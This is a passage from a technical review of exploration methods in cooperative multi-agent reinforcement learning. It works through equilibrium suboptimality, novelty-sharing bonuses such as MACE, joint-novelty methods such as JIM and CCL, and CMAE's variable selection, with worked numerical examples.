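Wang and colleagues reduce the dependence on S by letting each agent approximate its values with a function, such as a weighted sum of features. The original proof relies on a separate bandit algorithm for every state, so it no longer applies. Their method repeatedly collects data with a random mixture of all earlier policies, then relearns the values from the last step back to the first. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the number of agents, if the functions fit the game well enough and the agents share randomness.

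### When an equilibrium is not the team's best policy

A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but as *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out, an equilibrium can be suboptimal. In the Climb Game, two agents that have settled on a payoff of 7 satisfy V-learning's guarantee even though a payoff of 11 is available.

The algorithm of Song and colleagues for shared-reward teams shows why equilibria can be easy to find. One agent at a time learns its best response while the others keep their policies fixed. The agent that found the largest improvement then switches to its new policy, and the process repeats until no agent can improve the team's reward by more than a small amount. Each switch raises the reward, so the process must end. But because only one agent switches at a time, the process would stop if it reached the payoff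 of 7 in the Climb Game. The agents also have to take turns and compare their improvements, so this method needs more coordination than V-learning.

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, study games with many players whose payoff rules have a short description. They show that finding any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total reward than the worst one is NP-hard, even when the algorithm knows these rules. This means that no efficient algorithm can find a better equilibrium in general unless P = NP.

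Barman and Ligett's proof starts with a game in which finding a good joint action is NP-hard, and gives every player one extra action. If all players choose the extra action, they are in a poor equilibrium. A better equilibrium exists only if the original game has a joint action whose total reward reaches a given target, so deciding whether one exists is as hard as solving the original problem. The players' rewards differ in this construction, but Barman and Ligett extend the result to potential games, which include shared-reward teams.

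Despite these limits, decentralised agents can still eventually find the best policy, though the search can take a long time. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives an algorithm that provably leads to a team-optimal policy, when one exists, for agents that see the global state but not each other's actions.

### One rewarded combination among 15,625

Suppose six agents each choose one of five actions. One of the 5^6 = 15,625 joint actions gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. If the agents choose independently at random in every round, they need 15,625 rounds on average to find the rewarded one. If a coordinator keeps them from repeating a combination, they need (15,625 + 1)/2 = 7,813 rounds on average.

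If the rewarded combination is equally likely to be any of the 15,625, the chance of having found it after trying k different combinations is k/15,625, regardless of who chose them or what the agents told one another. No amount of shared information can improve on this. Coordination therefore halves the average number of tries, but adding a seventh agent with five actions still multiplies that number by about five.

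The saving is larger if the agents must try every combination, for example to be sure of finding the best of many different rewards. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two searches for a game with m joint actions. Coordinated agents need m rounds, while agents choosing at random need m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) on average. Their formula is for two agents, but it applies to any number of agents. For m = 15,625, random choices take about 160,000 rounds, roughly ten times as many as coordinated search. This ratio is approximately N ln A, so it grows linearly with the number of agents, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

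Agents can get this saving without messages if they agree on a schedule beforehand. In *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021), the agents step through the joint actions like a counter, with each agent's action as one digit. In the six-agent example, the last agent changes its action every round, the fifth every five rounds and the first every 3,125 rounds. Because all the agents know the schedule and receive the same reward, each can work out which joint action produced that reward.

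After this first pass, every agent calculates the same score for each joint action, based on its average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. All agents then play their parts in the joint action with the highest score, and use a fixed rule to break ties. Chang and colleagues bound the regret after T rounds by

3 Σ Δ_a + (6 + 4√2) log T × Σ 1/Δ_a,

where Δ_a is how far joint action a falls short of the best one on average, and the second sum leaves out the best. The regret grows slowly with time, but both sums run over the whole joint action space. The method also depends on everyone receiving exactly the same reward. When each agent receives its own random draw instead, their scores can differ, and Chang and colleagues construct a case in which regret then grows in proportion to time, even if the agents see each other's actions. Their alternative for such cases adds further rounds of scheduled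 exploration at increasingly long intervals.

V-learning does not avoid a long search either. In the six-agent game, the 15,600 joint actions with at least two wrong choices all earn no reward, and each is an equilibrium because no agent can earn a reward by changing only its own action.

Even completely random play nearly satisfies the definition. An agent that switched to its correct action would raise the chance of a reward from 1/15,625 to 1/3,125, a gain of only 0.000256. With ε = 0.01, the agents would meet V-learning's guarantee before they had learned anything. Ruling out random play requires an ε below 0.000256, which makes 1/ε² larger than 15 million. The worthless equilibria would remain even with ε = 0.

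### Feedback that removes the exponent

*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives a lower bound with a similar structure. The environment has a hidden sequence of H actions. An agent stays in a special state as long as it plays the correct next action, and one mistake sends it to a dead end. A team that explores in far fewer than H learning phases needs exponentially many agents to learn the environment, but with H phases a polynomial number is enough.

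Suppose the key has six symbols and each could be any of five actions, so there are again 15,625 possibilities. Five agents can each try a different first action, see which agent stays in the special state, and all start the next phase with that agent's action. By repeating this for each symbol, they find the key in six phases, or 30 attempts. They need so few attempts because they learn that the beginning of a sequence is right before they have the rest. With only one phase, they would have to choose all their sequences without this information.

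The same happens with joint actions if the reward is more informative. If the six agents received one point for each correct choice, they could change one agent's action at a time and keep any improvement. They would need at most 25 rounds, one for the starting combination and four for each agent's alternatives.

Structure in the task can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues consider a game with two agents and l actions each, where only one agent's action affects the payoff. Searching each agent's actions separately takes about l steps, compared with up to l² for the full table. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because l of the l² combinations give the highest payoff, so a random search would also find one in about l tries. Barman and Ligett found a more substantial exception to their hardness result in games where each player's reward depends only on its own action and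 a short summary of everyone's actions. In these games, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest possible total reward.

### Assuming that partners will cooperate

When the task does provide useful feedback, a better local learner can make better use of it. In *I2Q* (Jiang and Lu, 2022), each agent evaluates its actions as if its partners would respond as well as possible. In the Climb Game, this would give u1 a value of 11, whatever the partner currently does.

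For agent i, the method replaces the changing transition probabilities with "ideal" ones,

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = P(s′ | s, a_i, π*(s, a_i)),

where π*(s, a_i) is the partners' best joint response to action a_i in state s. These probabilities stay the same while the partners learn. Jiang and Lu prove that Q-learning with them gives each action the value it would have with the best possible partners. If there is only one optimal joint policy, each agent then finds its own part of it.

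The agent never sees its partners' actions, so it learns the value of moving from one state to another, regardless of who caused the move:

Q(s, s′) = r + γ max Q(s′, s″),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the states s″ that can follow s′. In a deterministic environment, the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. If one agent's action has led to several different next states, its partners must have made the difference. The agent therefore takes the most valuable of these states as the result of good cooperation, and trains a neural network to predict it.

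In a random environment, an agent may reach the best next state by luck and would then wrongly expect its partners to bring it about. The convergence proof therefore covers only deterministic environments. It also assumes that agents see the full state and that there is a single optimal joint policy, because with several, agents could choose parts of different ones. Claus and Boutilier's agents failed for this reason when they rated actions by their best possible reward. Jiang and Lu suggest breaking ties with a small, fixed random reward, but all agents would need to use the same one, so they would again have to agree on some randomness in advance.

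In 100 randomly generated games for two agents with three actions each, I2Q reached the best joint policy and ordinary independent Q-learning did not. More exploration also helped I2Q but harmed independent Q-learning, because I2Q's values do not depend on what the partners are currently doing. Being able to benefit from more exploration could matter for larger teams. If five agents each explore 70% of the time, all five explore at once in 17% of rounds, but this almost never happens if each explores 10% of the time.

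Jiang and Lu then tested up to five agents that each moved along a line. The team earned a reward of 1 per step if all agents were at the centre and 0.3 in an easier region, but nothing in the band between them. Standard independent learners always got stuck at a poor solution, as did a version that gave less weight to lower-than-expected rewards. I2Q always escaped, even with random movements up to 20% or 30% as large as the agents' own, but it sometimes failed at 40% and 50%.

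This is weaker evidence about team size than it may seem, because the radius of the good region was 0.13(N − 1), which grew from 0.13 for two agents to 0.52 for five. I2Q also improves how agents value outcomes they have already seen, so in the game with one rewarded combination, they would still have to find it by chance. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that fully decentralised methods may do worse than CTDE on some benchmarks, including hard StarCraft maps.

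### Policies with more than one peak

The shape of a policy can also limit exploration. Zhang and colleagues constructed a game in which Gaussian policies narrow around zero. Each policy starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1, and each update leaves the mean at 0 and increases the inverse of the variance by at least 0.128.

The agent's chance of success falls with every update, quickly enough that its total chance over unlimited training is at most 0.45. More training therefore cannot guarantee success even for one agent, whereas an agent with a fixed policy and any chance of success would eventually succeed. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate about the rewards the agent can already find, so errors in the critic are not the cause.

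Zhang and colleagues instead give each agent a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, typically 20 in their experiments. The resulting distribution over actions can have several peaks. To train the policy, the agent samples actions from its current version, gives more weight to those that score highly under its local critic, and adjusts the model to produce more actions like them. This update doesn't require the other agents' actions.

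This method had the highest average return on seven of eight tasks with continuous actions. The largest gains were in two StarCraft-like battles, where it scored 2.00 against 0.86 for the best competing method in one and 1.97 against 0.77 in the other. In a task where two robot hands pass an object, it scored 669 against 532. The gains were only about 1% to 7% in four tasks with simulated walking or standing robots, and the method lost on a communication task. Each result comes from three training runs.

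A comparison with Gaussian policies in the same algorithm gives better evidence about the cause. On one battle task, the Gaussian version settled early at a score of about 0.65, while the diffusion version reached about 2. In the first of the two battles, broader exploration made the diffusion agents do worse than the competing methods early in training. In the robot-hand task, choosing an action took about 0.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4, and a training step took 3.7 instead of 2.6.

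The local critic still averages over the partners' actions, so action shadowing can remain. Zhang and colleagues' convergence result is for Nash equilibria and does not guarantee that the agents find the best one.

### Estimating teammates' influence from a shared object

Agents that handle the same object can learn something about one another from how it moves. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this in *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, where three robot arms lift a disk from 0.896 to 1.36 metres while keeping it level. Each arm controls three joints, so an arm that predicted its two teammates' actions directly would have to estimate six numbers, and more if arms were added.

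The method instead gives each arm a small network that takes the disk's height and tilt and outputs two numbers meant to represent the combined influence of all the other arms. The arm's policy receives these two numbers, the arm's joint angles and the state of the disk. The size of the network does not depend on the number of arms.

Luo and colleagues ran each of three versions ten times, for 40,000 episodes per run. All three versions used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their actions.

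| Version | What each policy receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | All joint angles and the disk's state | Ten of ten runs succeeded |
| Decentralised with influence estimate | Own joint angles, the disk's state and the estimate | Nine of ten succeeded, but training was slower |
| Decentralised without estimate | Own joint angles and the disk's state | Training converged poorly |

In the one failed run with the estimate, the arms lifted the disk to about 1.3 metres. Luo and colleagues conclude that the improvement over the third version comes from modelling the teammates' influence, since both versions receive the state of the disk.

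But the two numbers may not measure this influence. The network calculates them from the disk's current height and tilt, which the policy already has, so they add no new information. Training adjusts the network to raise the critic's estimate of future reward, without comparing the numbers with what the other arms did. The benefit may therefore come from a more useful representation of the disk or from the way the extra network changes training.

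The task is also much easier to explore than one with a single rewarded combination. The reward increases with the disk's height and decreases with its tilt, so the arms receive feedback long before they complete the lift. Luo and colleagues designed the method for growing teams, but these experiments used only three arms.

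## Sharing one number per step: novelty exchange in MACE

When a task gives no reward until the team has finished it, agents depend on novelty bonuses to explore. But an agent that counts only its own visits can misjudge what is new to the team, because it may be somewhere familiar while a teammate is about to reach somewhere new.

Suppose a door stays open only while a robot stands on a switch. Robot A is on the switch and robot B is at the door. If A stays, it makes its 50th visit to the switch, and B can enter a room for the first time. If A moves to the next square, it makes its 10th visit there, but the door shuts and B makes its 50th visit to its current square. With a bonus of one divided by the number of visits, the two choices compare as follows.

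| | A's novelty | B's novelty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays on the switch | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| A steps off | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

When A is rewarded only for its own novelty, it earns five times as much by stepping off as by staying, but stepping off stops B from exploring the new room. Staying earns A more than eight times as much as stepping off when the reward is the summed novelty.

### Adding up the team's novelty

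Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, turn this sum into a training method called MACE, short for Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration. At every training step, each agent sends all its teammates one floating-point number, the novelty of what it has just observed. Every agent then receives the bonus

r_nov = Σ_j u_j,

where u_j is the novelty that agent j reported and the sum includes the agent's own score. The agents stop communicating once training ends. MACE is therefore not fully decentralised in the strict sense, but its messages are small. In one of the test environments an observation consists of 38 numbers, although in the simplest it has only three.

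Each agent measures novelty against its own history, so the number it sends doesn't show where it is or whether a teammate has already been there. The sum helps with the switch but doesn't stop agents from repeating each other's searches. When B enters an area that only A has explored, B still reports a novelty of 1, and the sum gives both agents the bonus.

To avoid this duplication, B would need to know how familiar its location is to A. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried sharing novelty this way, using centralised training. Every agent's novelty function scores every other agent's observations. One of their bonuses takes the minimum of these scores, so it is high only in places that no agent knows well. They tested it in a grid where agents collect treasure, with six runs per method. The table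 gives the average number of treasures two agents found.

| Task | Own novelty | Minimum across the team |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all the treasures between them | 0.14 | 1.62 |
| Both collect the same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Each collects its own assigned treasure | 1.39 | 0.67 |

Discouraging duplication helped a lot on tasks where the agents should split up, but it seems to have hurt when both had to reach the same place.

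Iqbal and Sha also proposed that an agent's bonus should approach zero wherever its own novelty does, so that its teammates' scores can't keep drawing it back to the same place. MACE breaks this rule, and in the door example it has to, because A must stay on a switch it knows well.

### Rewarding actions that help teammates explore

The summed bonus rewards A for B's discoveries even when A had nothing to do with them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had found in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* that adding a teammate's bonuses and value estimates to an agent's reward made the reward noisy for this reason. MACE therefore has a second bonus, for actions associated with teammates' later discoveries.

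The method first adds up the novelty that teammate j collects from step t to the end of the episode, with later novelty discounted by γ:

z_j = Σ_{t′ ≥ t} γ^(t′ − t) u_j(t′).

Agent i's influence bonus from teammate j is then

z_j × log [ p(a_i | o_i, z_j) / π_i(a_i | o_i) ],

where o_i is the agent's observation and a_i its action. The denominator is the probability that the agent's policy gives to this action. The numerator is the probability that the agent took this action, given its observation and how much novelty the teammate went on to collect. If an action is unusually common before large discoveries, the logarithm is positive. If the two are unrelated, it is zero, however much the teammate discovers.

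On average, this bonus equals what Jiang and colleagues call the weighted mutual information between the agent's action and the teammate's later novelty. Ordinary mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It would give the same value to an action that determines whether a teammate finds nothing or very little as to one that determines whether it finds a great deal. The weighted version multiplies each term by z_j, so large discoveries count for more.

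The paper illustrates this with two states. In each, the agent has two actions, and the teammate's later novelty is 1, 5 or 9 with these probabilities:

| | Novelty 1 | Novelty 5 | Novelty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, action 1** | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **State 1, action 2** | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| **State 2, action 1** | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| **State 2, action 2** | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If the agent chooses both actions equally often, the mutual information is 0.31 in both states, using natural logarithms. The weighted version is 0.93 in state 1 and 2.17 in state 2, where the agent's choice can lead to the largest discoveries.

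The bonus for a single step can be negative. In state 2, when the teammate collects a novelty of 9, the agent has taken action 2 in 89% of cases. An agent that took action 2 then gets 9 × ln(0.89/0.5), or about 5.2. An agent that took action 1 gets about −13.5, even though its teammate collected the same novelty. In state 1, a novelty of 9 is equally likely after either action, so the bonus is zero. The bonus also shrinks towards zero as an agent settles on one action, because its action can then be predicted without knowing the teammate's novelty.

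The complete reward for agent i is

r_ext + Σ_j u_j + λ Σ_{j≠i} z_j log [ p(a_i | o_i, z_j) / π_i(a_i | o_i) ],

where r_ext is the task's own reward and λ sets the weight of the influence bonus.

### How an agent trains

Each agent runs independent PPO with its own network. For every episode, an agent goes through these steps:

1. At each step it acts, receives the task reward and its next observation, and calculates the novelty of that observation.
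2. It sends this number to its teammates, receives theirs and stores them all.
3. When the episode ends, it calculates each teammate's z_j for every step from the stored numbers, so this takes no further messages.
4. It updates its estimate of p(a_i | o_i, z_j).
5. It calculates the complete reward for each step and uses it to update its policy.

In small grids, the agent estimates p by counting how often each action occurred with each observation and level of z_j. Novelty falls throughout training, which would soon make fixed levels useless, so the agent sorts each batch of scores into five bands by rank before adding them up. It keeps data from the ten latest batches. Using only the latest batch worked less well in two of the three grid tasks, probably because the estimates were noisy. Using fifty, many of which came from outdated policies, also worked less well in two of the three. Although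 the messages are small, each agent needs a table of about 35 million entries per teammate in the largest grid task. In more complex environments, a neural network estimates p instead.

The method for measuring novelty also varies. The grid experiments use a bonus of 10/√n for the nth visit, so the fiftieth visit still earns 14% of the first visit's bonus, compared with 2% under the 1/n rule. Elsewhere, MACE uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed, random network. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more observations like them.

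### Doors, kitchens and battles

Jiang and colleagues tested MACE on three tasks in 30-by-30 grids. The first two are based on tasks that Wang and colleagues introduced. Each agent sees its own position and which doors are open, and gets a reward of 100 only when the whole team is in the target room. An episode lasts at most 300 steps.

- **Pass:** Two agents start in the left room, and the target is on the right. The door between them is open only while an agent stands on a switch, and each room has one. One agent must hold the door for the other, which must then find the second switch and let its partner in.
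- **SecretRoom:** There are three rooms on the right, and only one is the target. The switch on the left opens all three doors, while the switch in each right-hand room opens only that room's door.
- **MultiRoom:** Three agents face five doors and four switches, and have to let one another through in a particular order.

In another set of tasks, based on the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two agents. The left agent can reach the tomatoes and the serving area, and the right agent can reach the pot and dishes. They must pass a tomato across, cook it, put the soup in a dish and pass it back, and they get no reward until they serve it. One version lets them pass items only at the middle of the counter, and another has a larger kitchen.

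The remaining three tests are StarCraft battles. In one, two Marines fight a Zealot and are rewarded only for winning. In the other two, teams of three and eight Marines fight equal numbers of enemy Marines and are also rewarded for each kill, so the feedback is less sparse.

### What each bonus contributed

Jiang and colleagues compared MACE with versions without one or both of its additions. They ran each method five times on Pass and eight times on every other task.

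| Bonus | Grid tasks | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Own novelty only | Solved none of the three | Worse than MACE |
| Own novelty and influence | Better than own novelty alone | Worse than summed novelty |
| Summed novelty | Better than own novelty alone | Second best |
| Summed novelty and influence (MACE) | Best on all three | Best on all three |

In StarCraft, MACE learned faster than the other versions or won more often. On a harder battle with frequent rewards, it did much better than independent PPO without bonuses but only slightly better than summed novelty alone.

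MACE did worse on every grid task when Jiang and colleagues removed either part of the influence bonus. They tested the bonus without the factor z_j, which leaves ordinary mutual information, and without the logarithm. A map of the bonuses in Pass helps explain why the influence bonus works. It was highest right around the first switch, while the summed novelty was higher across the whole lower part of the room. On Pass, adding the team's scores worked better than taking the highest one.

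With local novelty alone, three of eight runs learned to win every time in the battle between teams of three Marines, but none did with two Marines against a Zealot. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to coupling. Against the Zealot, one Marine must run away while the other shoots, whereas three Marines can learn to fire at enemies more independently. This fits the distinction between coupled tasks and parallel search, but the rewards for kills may also explain some of the difference.

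The influence bonus also needs careful tuning. In the grids, a weight λ of 0.01 did much better than 0.1 or 0.001. The StarCraft battles used values from 0.005 to 1, a 200-fold range. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) similarly criticises exploration bonuses based on mutual information as often brittle to tune.

### Where the sum falls short

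Two agents can each be in a familiar place while their combination of places is new to the team. Suppose A has stood on the switch 200 times and B has stood at the door 200 times, but never at the same moment. When they first do both at once, as the task requires, their summed novelty is only 0.01. A bonus for new joint observations, like the one Aydeniz and colleagues use, would be high. With MACE, the larger reward comes only once B has gone through the door, so the agents must first reach this combination with little reward from the summed novelty. The influence bonus doesn't solve this problem, because it must be learned from past episodes in which actions preceded discoveries.

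Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum only approximates team novelty, but an exact measure would not necessarily work better. When Wang and colleagues gave decentralised PPO agents a bonus for the novelty of the true joint state, the agents still failed to learn Pass. A central controller with the same bonus learned it, as did decentralised agents with bonuses for influencing each other. The gap between local and team novelty is therefore only part of the problem, since agents also have to work out which of their actions helped.

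An appendix to the MACE paper compares MACE with methods that use central information during training. MAPPO, which has a centralised critic but no novelty bonus, failed on all three grid tasks. So did MASER, a centralised exploration method, though Jiang and colleagues ran it with default settings that seem to suit StarCraft. MACE also beat both in the battle against the Zealot.

Jiang and colleagues concede that another centralised method, Liu and colleagues' CMAE, learns from fewer samples than MACE. CMAE uses the global state to choose shared exploration goals. It solved Pass and a slightly smaller version of SecretRoom in every run within 3 million steps. Jiang and colleagues trained MACE for 40 million steps on Pass and 80 million on SecretRoom. The comparison is rough because the learning algorithms differ and MACE may not have needed all of its training steps. But sharing one number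 per step probably requires much more experience than using the full state, when that is available.

Pooling visit counts alone did not close this gap. Liu and colleagues also tested Q-learning agents with a novelty bonus based on counts shared across the team, and these agents earned no reward on either task within 3 million steps.

There is little evidence on how MACE scales with team size. Jiang and colleagues used teams of two, three and eight, but did not vary the number of agents within one task. Every agent must message every other, so eight agents send 56 messages per step. Each agent also needs a separate estimate of p for every teammate. For the team of eight, they replaced these with a single estimate based on the teammates' total novelty, which worked about as well as the original on MultiRoom with three agents. Since this version uses only totals, agents could perhaps pass a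 running sum along a chain instead of messaging every teammate, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

### Later work on sharing novelty

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) used novelty sharing to discourage agents from duplicating each other's exploration. The agents chase a moving target, and a situation stops counting as new for every agent once k of them have met it. With k = 1, the team improved faster at first, but agents with separate novelty scores later overtook it. Higher values of k did worse. The experiment used 15 runs per method on a single task where one agent can catch the target alone, so it does not test whether shared novelty helps an agent learn to hold a door for a teammate.

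In *MIR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied tasks closer to Pass. Their method, which uses centralised training, rewards an agent when a teammate observes something new, and the bonus is larger if the agent's own observations are also new. Adding this to an existing novelty bonus raised the best average reward from 0.44 to 1.25, out of a possible 2, on a 16-by-16 map with two agents, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.60 on an 8-by-8 map with three agents. On the largest three-agent map, the reward stayed close to zero with every method. Chen and colleagues warn that the bonus may do harm in difficult tasks that don't need cooperation.

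Agents may also be able to adjust their curiosity without exchanging anything. In *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025), each agent infers its teammates' intentions by observing them and adjusts its own novelty bonus accordingly. These inferences have less effect while they are unreliable, as they are early in training. Pan and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three sets of sparse-reward tasks. However, an agent can only update its inferences about teammates it can see, which would be a problem when a closed door separates them.

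## Rewarding new joint situations, and avoiding the joint space

MACE adds up what is new to each agent, so it can miss a new combination of familiar places. If training can use every agent's information, a central trainer can measure the novelty of the combination directly. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so some researchers look for a smaller space to search.

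### One bonus for the whole team

*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) presents JIM, a method that rewards agents for reaching new joint situations. JIM joins all the agents' observations into one list and calculates a single novelty bonus from it, which every agent receives on top of the task reward. The agents still act on their own observations, as in other CTDE methods.

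When the joint observation changes from o to o′, the bonus is

max[ RND(o′) − 0.5 RND(o), 0 ] × √(2b(o′)).

RND is the prediction error from random network distillation, which MACE also uses. The first factor is positive if o′ is more than half as unfamiliar as o, and it fades during training. The second factor depends on b, which compares o′ with the team's earlier observations in the same episode. If the team keeps returning to one joint observation, b is roughly inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits. This discourages agents from collecting the bonus by moving back and forth. When Toquebiau and colleagues removed either factor, the agents did much worse.

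One test of JIM used a game designed to produce action shadowing. Two agents each move along a line of 40 positions, and their reward depends on both positions. A broad slope leads towards a reward of 0, while a narrow peak in the opposite corner is worth 12. A local bonus soon wears off because each agent has only 40 positions of its own to explore, even though there are 1,600 pairs of positions.

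Toquebiau and colleagues used QMIX, a CTDE method that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. They ran it 15 times without a bonus, with local bonuses and with JIM, at each of three peak widths. Local bonuses helped, but JIM helped more. At the narrowest width, QMIX without a bonus never found a positive reward.

With four agents there are 2.56 million combinations of positions. JIM found the peak in 8 of 11 runs, plain QMIX in two, and local bonuses in none. This is good evidence for joint novelty over local novelty, but it doesn't show how much more search larger teams need, because Toquebiau and colleagues had to widen the peak to make the task solvable. The reward was positive within 4 positions of the peak in one of the two-agent versions, and within about 23 with four agents.

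They also had to reduce each agent's initial rate of random actions from 30% to 10%. With four agents, this lowers the share of steps with at least one random action from 76% to 34%.

Two simulated robot tasks help show when joint novelty matters. In the first, two robots earn a reward of 10 per step if both stand on red landmarks, 2 if both stand on blue and 1 if both stand on yellow. One robot alone on blue or yellow earns 0.5, but one alone on red earns nothing. With JIM, the robots reached red in more than half of 11 runs and blue in the rest. With local bonuses, they reached red in only two runs and often finished with just one robot on a blue or yellow landmark. Without a bonus, they almost always settled on blue.

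In the second task, two robots push a box to a corner. QMIX failed without a bonus, but worked about equally well with a local bonus or a joint one. Toquebiau and colleagues explain that one robot can push this box alone, so the agents gain nothing from exploring combinations of positions.

### Crediting one agent for the team's exploration

JIM gives every agent the same bonus, including agents that did nothing to reach the new situation. Counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) rewards, which Aydeniz and colleagues propose, are meant to isolate each agent's contribution. They start from the difference

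log p(o_i | o_−i) − log p(õ_i | o_−i),

where o_i is agent i's current observation, õ_i is its previous one, and o_−i stands for its teammates' current observations. The second term describes what would have happened if agent i had stayed as it was while everyone else moved. The trainer estimates the difference as follows:

1. A fixed, random network compresses each agent's observation into four numbers, and the trainer joins these into one list for the team.
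2. For both the actual list and the counterfactual one, the trainer finds the distance to the k-th nearest list in memory. It uses the larger distance as a radius.
3. Within this radius, it counts how many of agent i's own stored observations lie near the current one, n, and near the previous one, m.
4. It calculates ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.
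5. It reverses the sign, applies the function ln(1 + eˣ) to make the result positive, and caps it at 5.

Because the last step reverses the sign, CCL's bonus is larger when the agent's current observation is rarer than its previous one. The bonus is about 2.2 if the current observation has 2 neighbours and the previous one has 20, and about 0.1 if the counts are swapped. CCL therefore works more like a bonus for moving somewhere less familiar than a reward for observations that fit the team's joint behaviour, which is how Aydeniz and colleagues describe it. Teammates affect the bonus only through the radius.

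An agent whose observation does not change has two equal counts, so its bonus is always ln 2, or 0.69. In the switch-and-door example, robot A may observe nothing new while it holds the door for robot B. CCL then gives A nothing extra for B's discovery, while JIM would reward both robots. CCL may therefore be better suited to tasks where agents must gather in one place than to tasks where one agent must wait for another.

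### How difficulty grows with the coupling factor

Aydeniz and colleagues tested CCL with simulated rovers that must observe a distant target. Here, the coupling factor is the number of rovers that must be near the target at once. The team receives its reward only at the end of a 50-step episode.

Suppose each rover is near a given target 10% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the resulting chance that enough rovers are there at any one moment, for the team sizes in the experiments.

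| Coupling factor | Team with one target | Chance | Team with two targets | Chance at a given target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 rovers | 0.1% | 6 rovers | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4 rovers | 0.01% | 8 rovers | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5 rovers | 0.001% | 10 rovers | 0.16% |
| 6 | 6 rovers | 0.0001% | Not tested | – |

With one target, every rover had to take part, and each increase in the coupling factor made success by chance ten times less likely. With two targets, half the rovers were spare, so the chance of success fell more slowly.

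Aydeniz and colleagues compared CCL with a local bonus that rewards an agent for observations unlike its earlier ones in the same episode, using ten runs per method. With one target, agents with the local bonus failed at every coupling factor from 3 to 6, while agents with CCL learned to observe the target. With two targets, the local bonus did moderately well, but CCL did better at all three coupling factors tested.

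Adding the local bonus to CCL sped up learning when there were two targets, but helped less when there was only one. The best weight for the local bonus was 0.5 where the bonus did moderately well on its own and 0.1 where it failed on its own.

The comparison may favour CCL for another reason. In the rover tests, Aydeniz and colleagues multiply the bonus by the target's value when a rover comes within range, which gives the agents a hint about the task. They describe using this hint with CCL and with the mixture, but do not say whether agents with only the local bonus also had it. CCL also did better without the hint, in three games where three agents face an adversary.

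CCL becomes harder to calculate as teams grow. With four numbers per agent, the joint list has 40 numbers for ten rovers and would have 512 for 128 rovers. In so many dimensions, almost every past situation is far away, so counts of neighbours are less informative. Aydeniz and colleagues acknowledge that their density estimates become less accurate in larger teams.

Any novelty bonus also needs a suitable weight. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that coordination collapses if the bonus is too large and rare strategies go undiscovered if it is too small. Their method lowers the weight as the team's reward rises, and lowers it further for agents whose novelty scores fluctuate. It achieved the highest or statistically tied reward on seven benchmarks, including battles with teams of 8 and 27. But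 an agent's score can fluctuate because its discoveries depend on its teammates, so in a coupled task this method might weaken the bonus for agents that need to explore together.

### Searching a few variables at a time

A team can explore only the variables that affect its reward, instead of rewarding every new combination. Liu and colleagues support this idea with the two-agent game mentioned earlier, where only one agent's action affects the payoff.

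If two agents each have l = 10 actions, there are 100 joint actions. A separate search tries each agent's ten actions while the other agent's action stays fixed, which takes at most 2l = 20 tries. One of these tries must give the highest payoff, because they include every action of the agent whose action determines the payoff. In a joint search, ten of the 100 combinations give the highest payoff, but the team could try the other 90 first and succeed only on try 91. In general, a joint search takes at most l² − l + 1 tries, which is why the comparison is between l and l².

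Separate search has no such advantage on average. If only one of its 20 combinations is good, it takes an average of 10.5 tries, while a joint search in random order without repeats takes about 9.2.

Choosing the right variables can help much more when some situations are hard to reach. In Liu and colleagues' Push-Box task, two agents must push a heavy box to the wall of a 15-by-15 grid, and the box moves only if both push in the same direction at once. The positions of the agents and the box have 225³, or about 11.4 million, combinations, but the reward depends only on the box's 225 positions. Agents that seek new joint states could go through 50,625 pairs of their own positions without moving the box, whereas agents that seek new positions for the box have to push it.

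Their method, cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), does not know in advance that the box matters. It first keeps separate visit counts for each variable, such as the box's horizontal position, and calculates how evenly the visits are spread:

η = −Σ p log p / log K,

where p is the share of visits to each value and K is the number of values seen so far. A variable with evenly spread visits has η = 1. If the box has been in one column for 98% of the time and in the next column for 2%, η is about 0.14. CMAE chooses variables at random with weights proportional to e^(−η), so if these were the only two, it would choose the box about 70% of the time.

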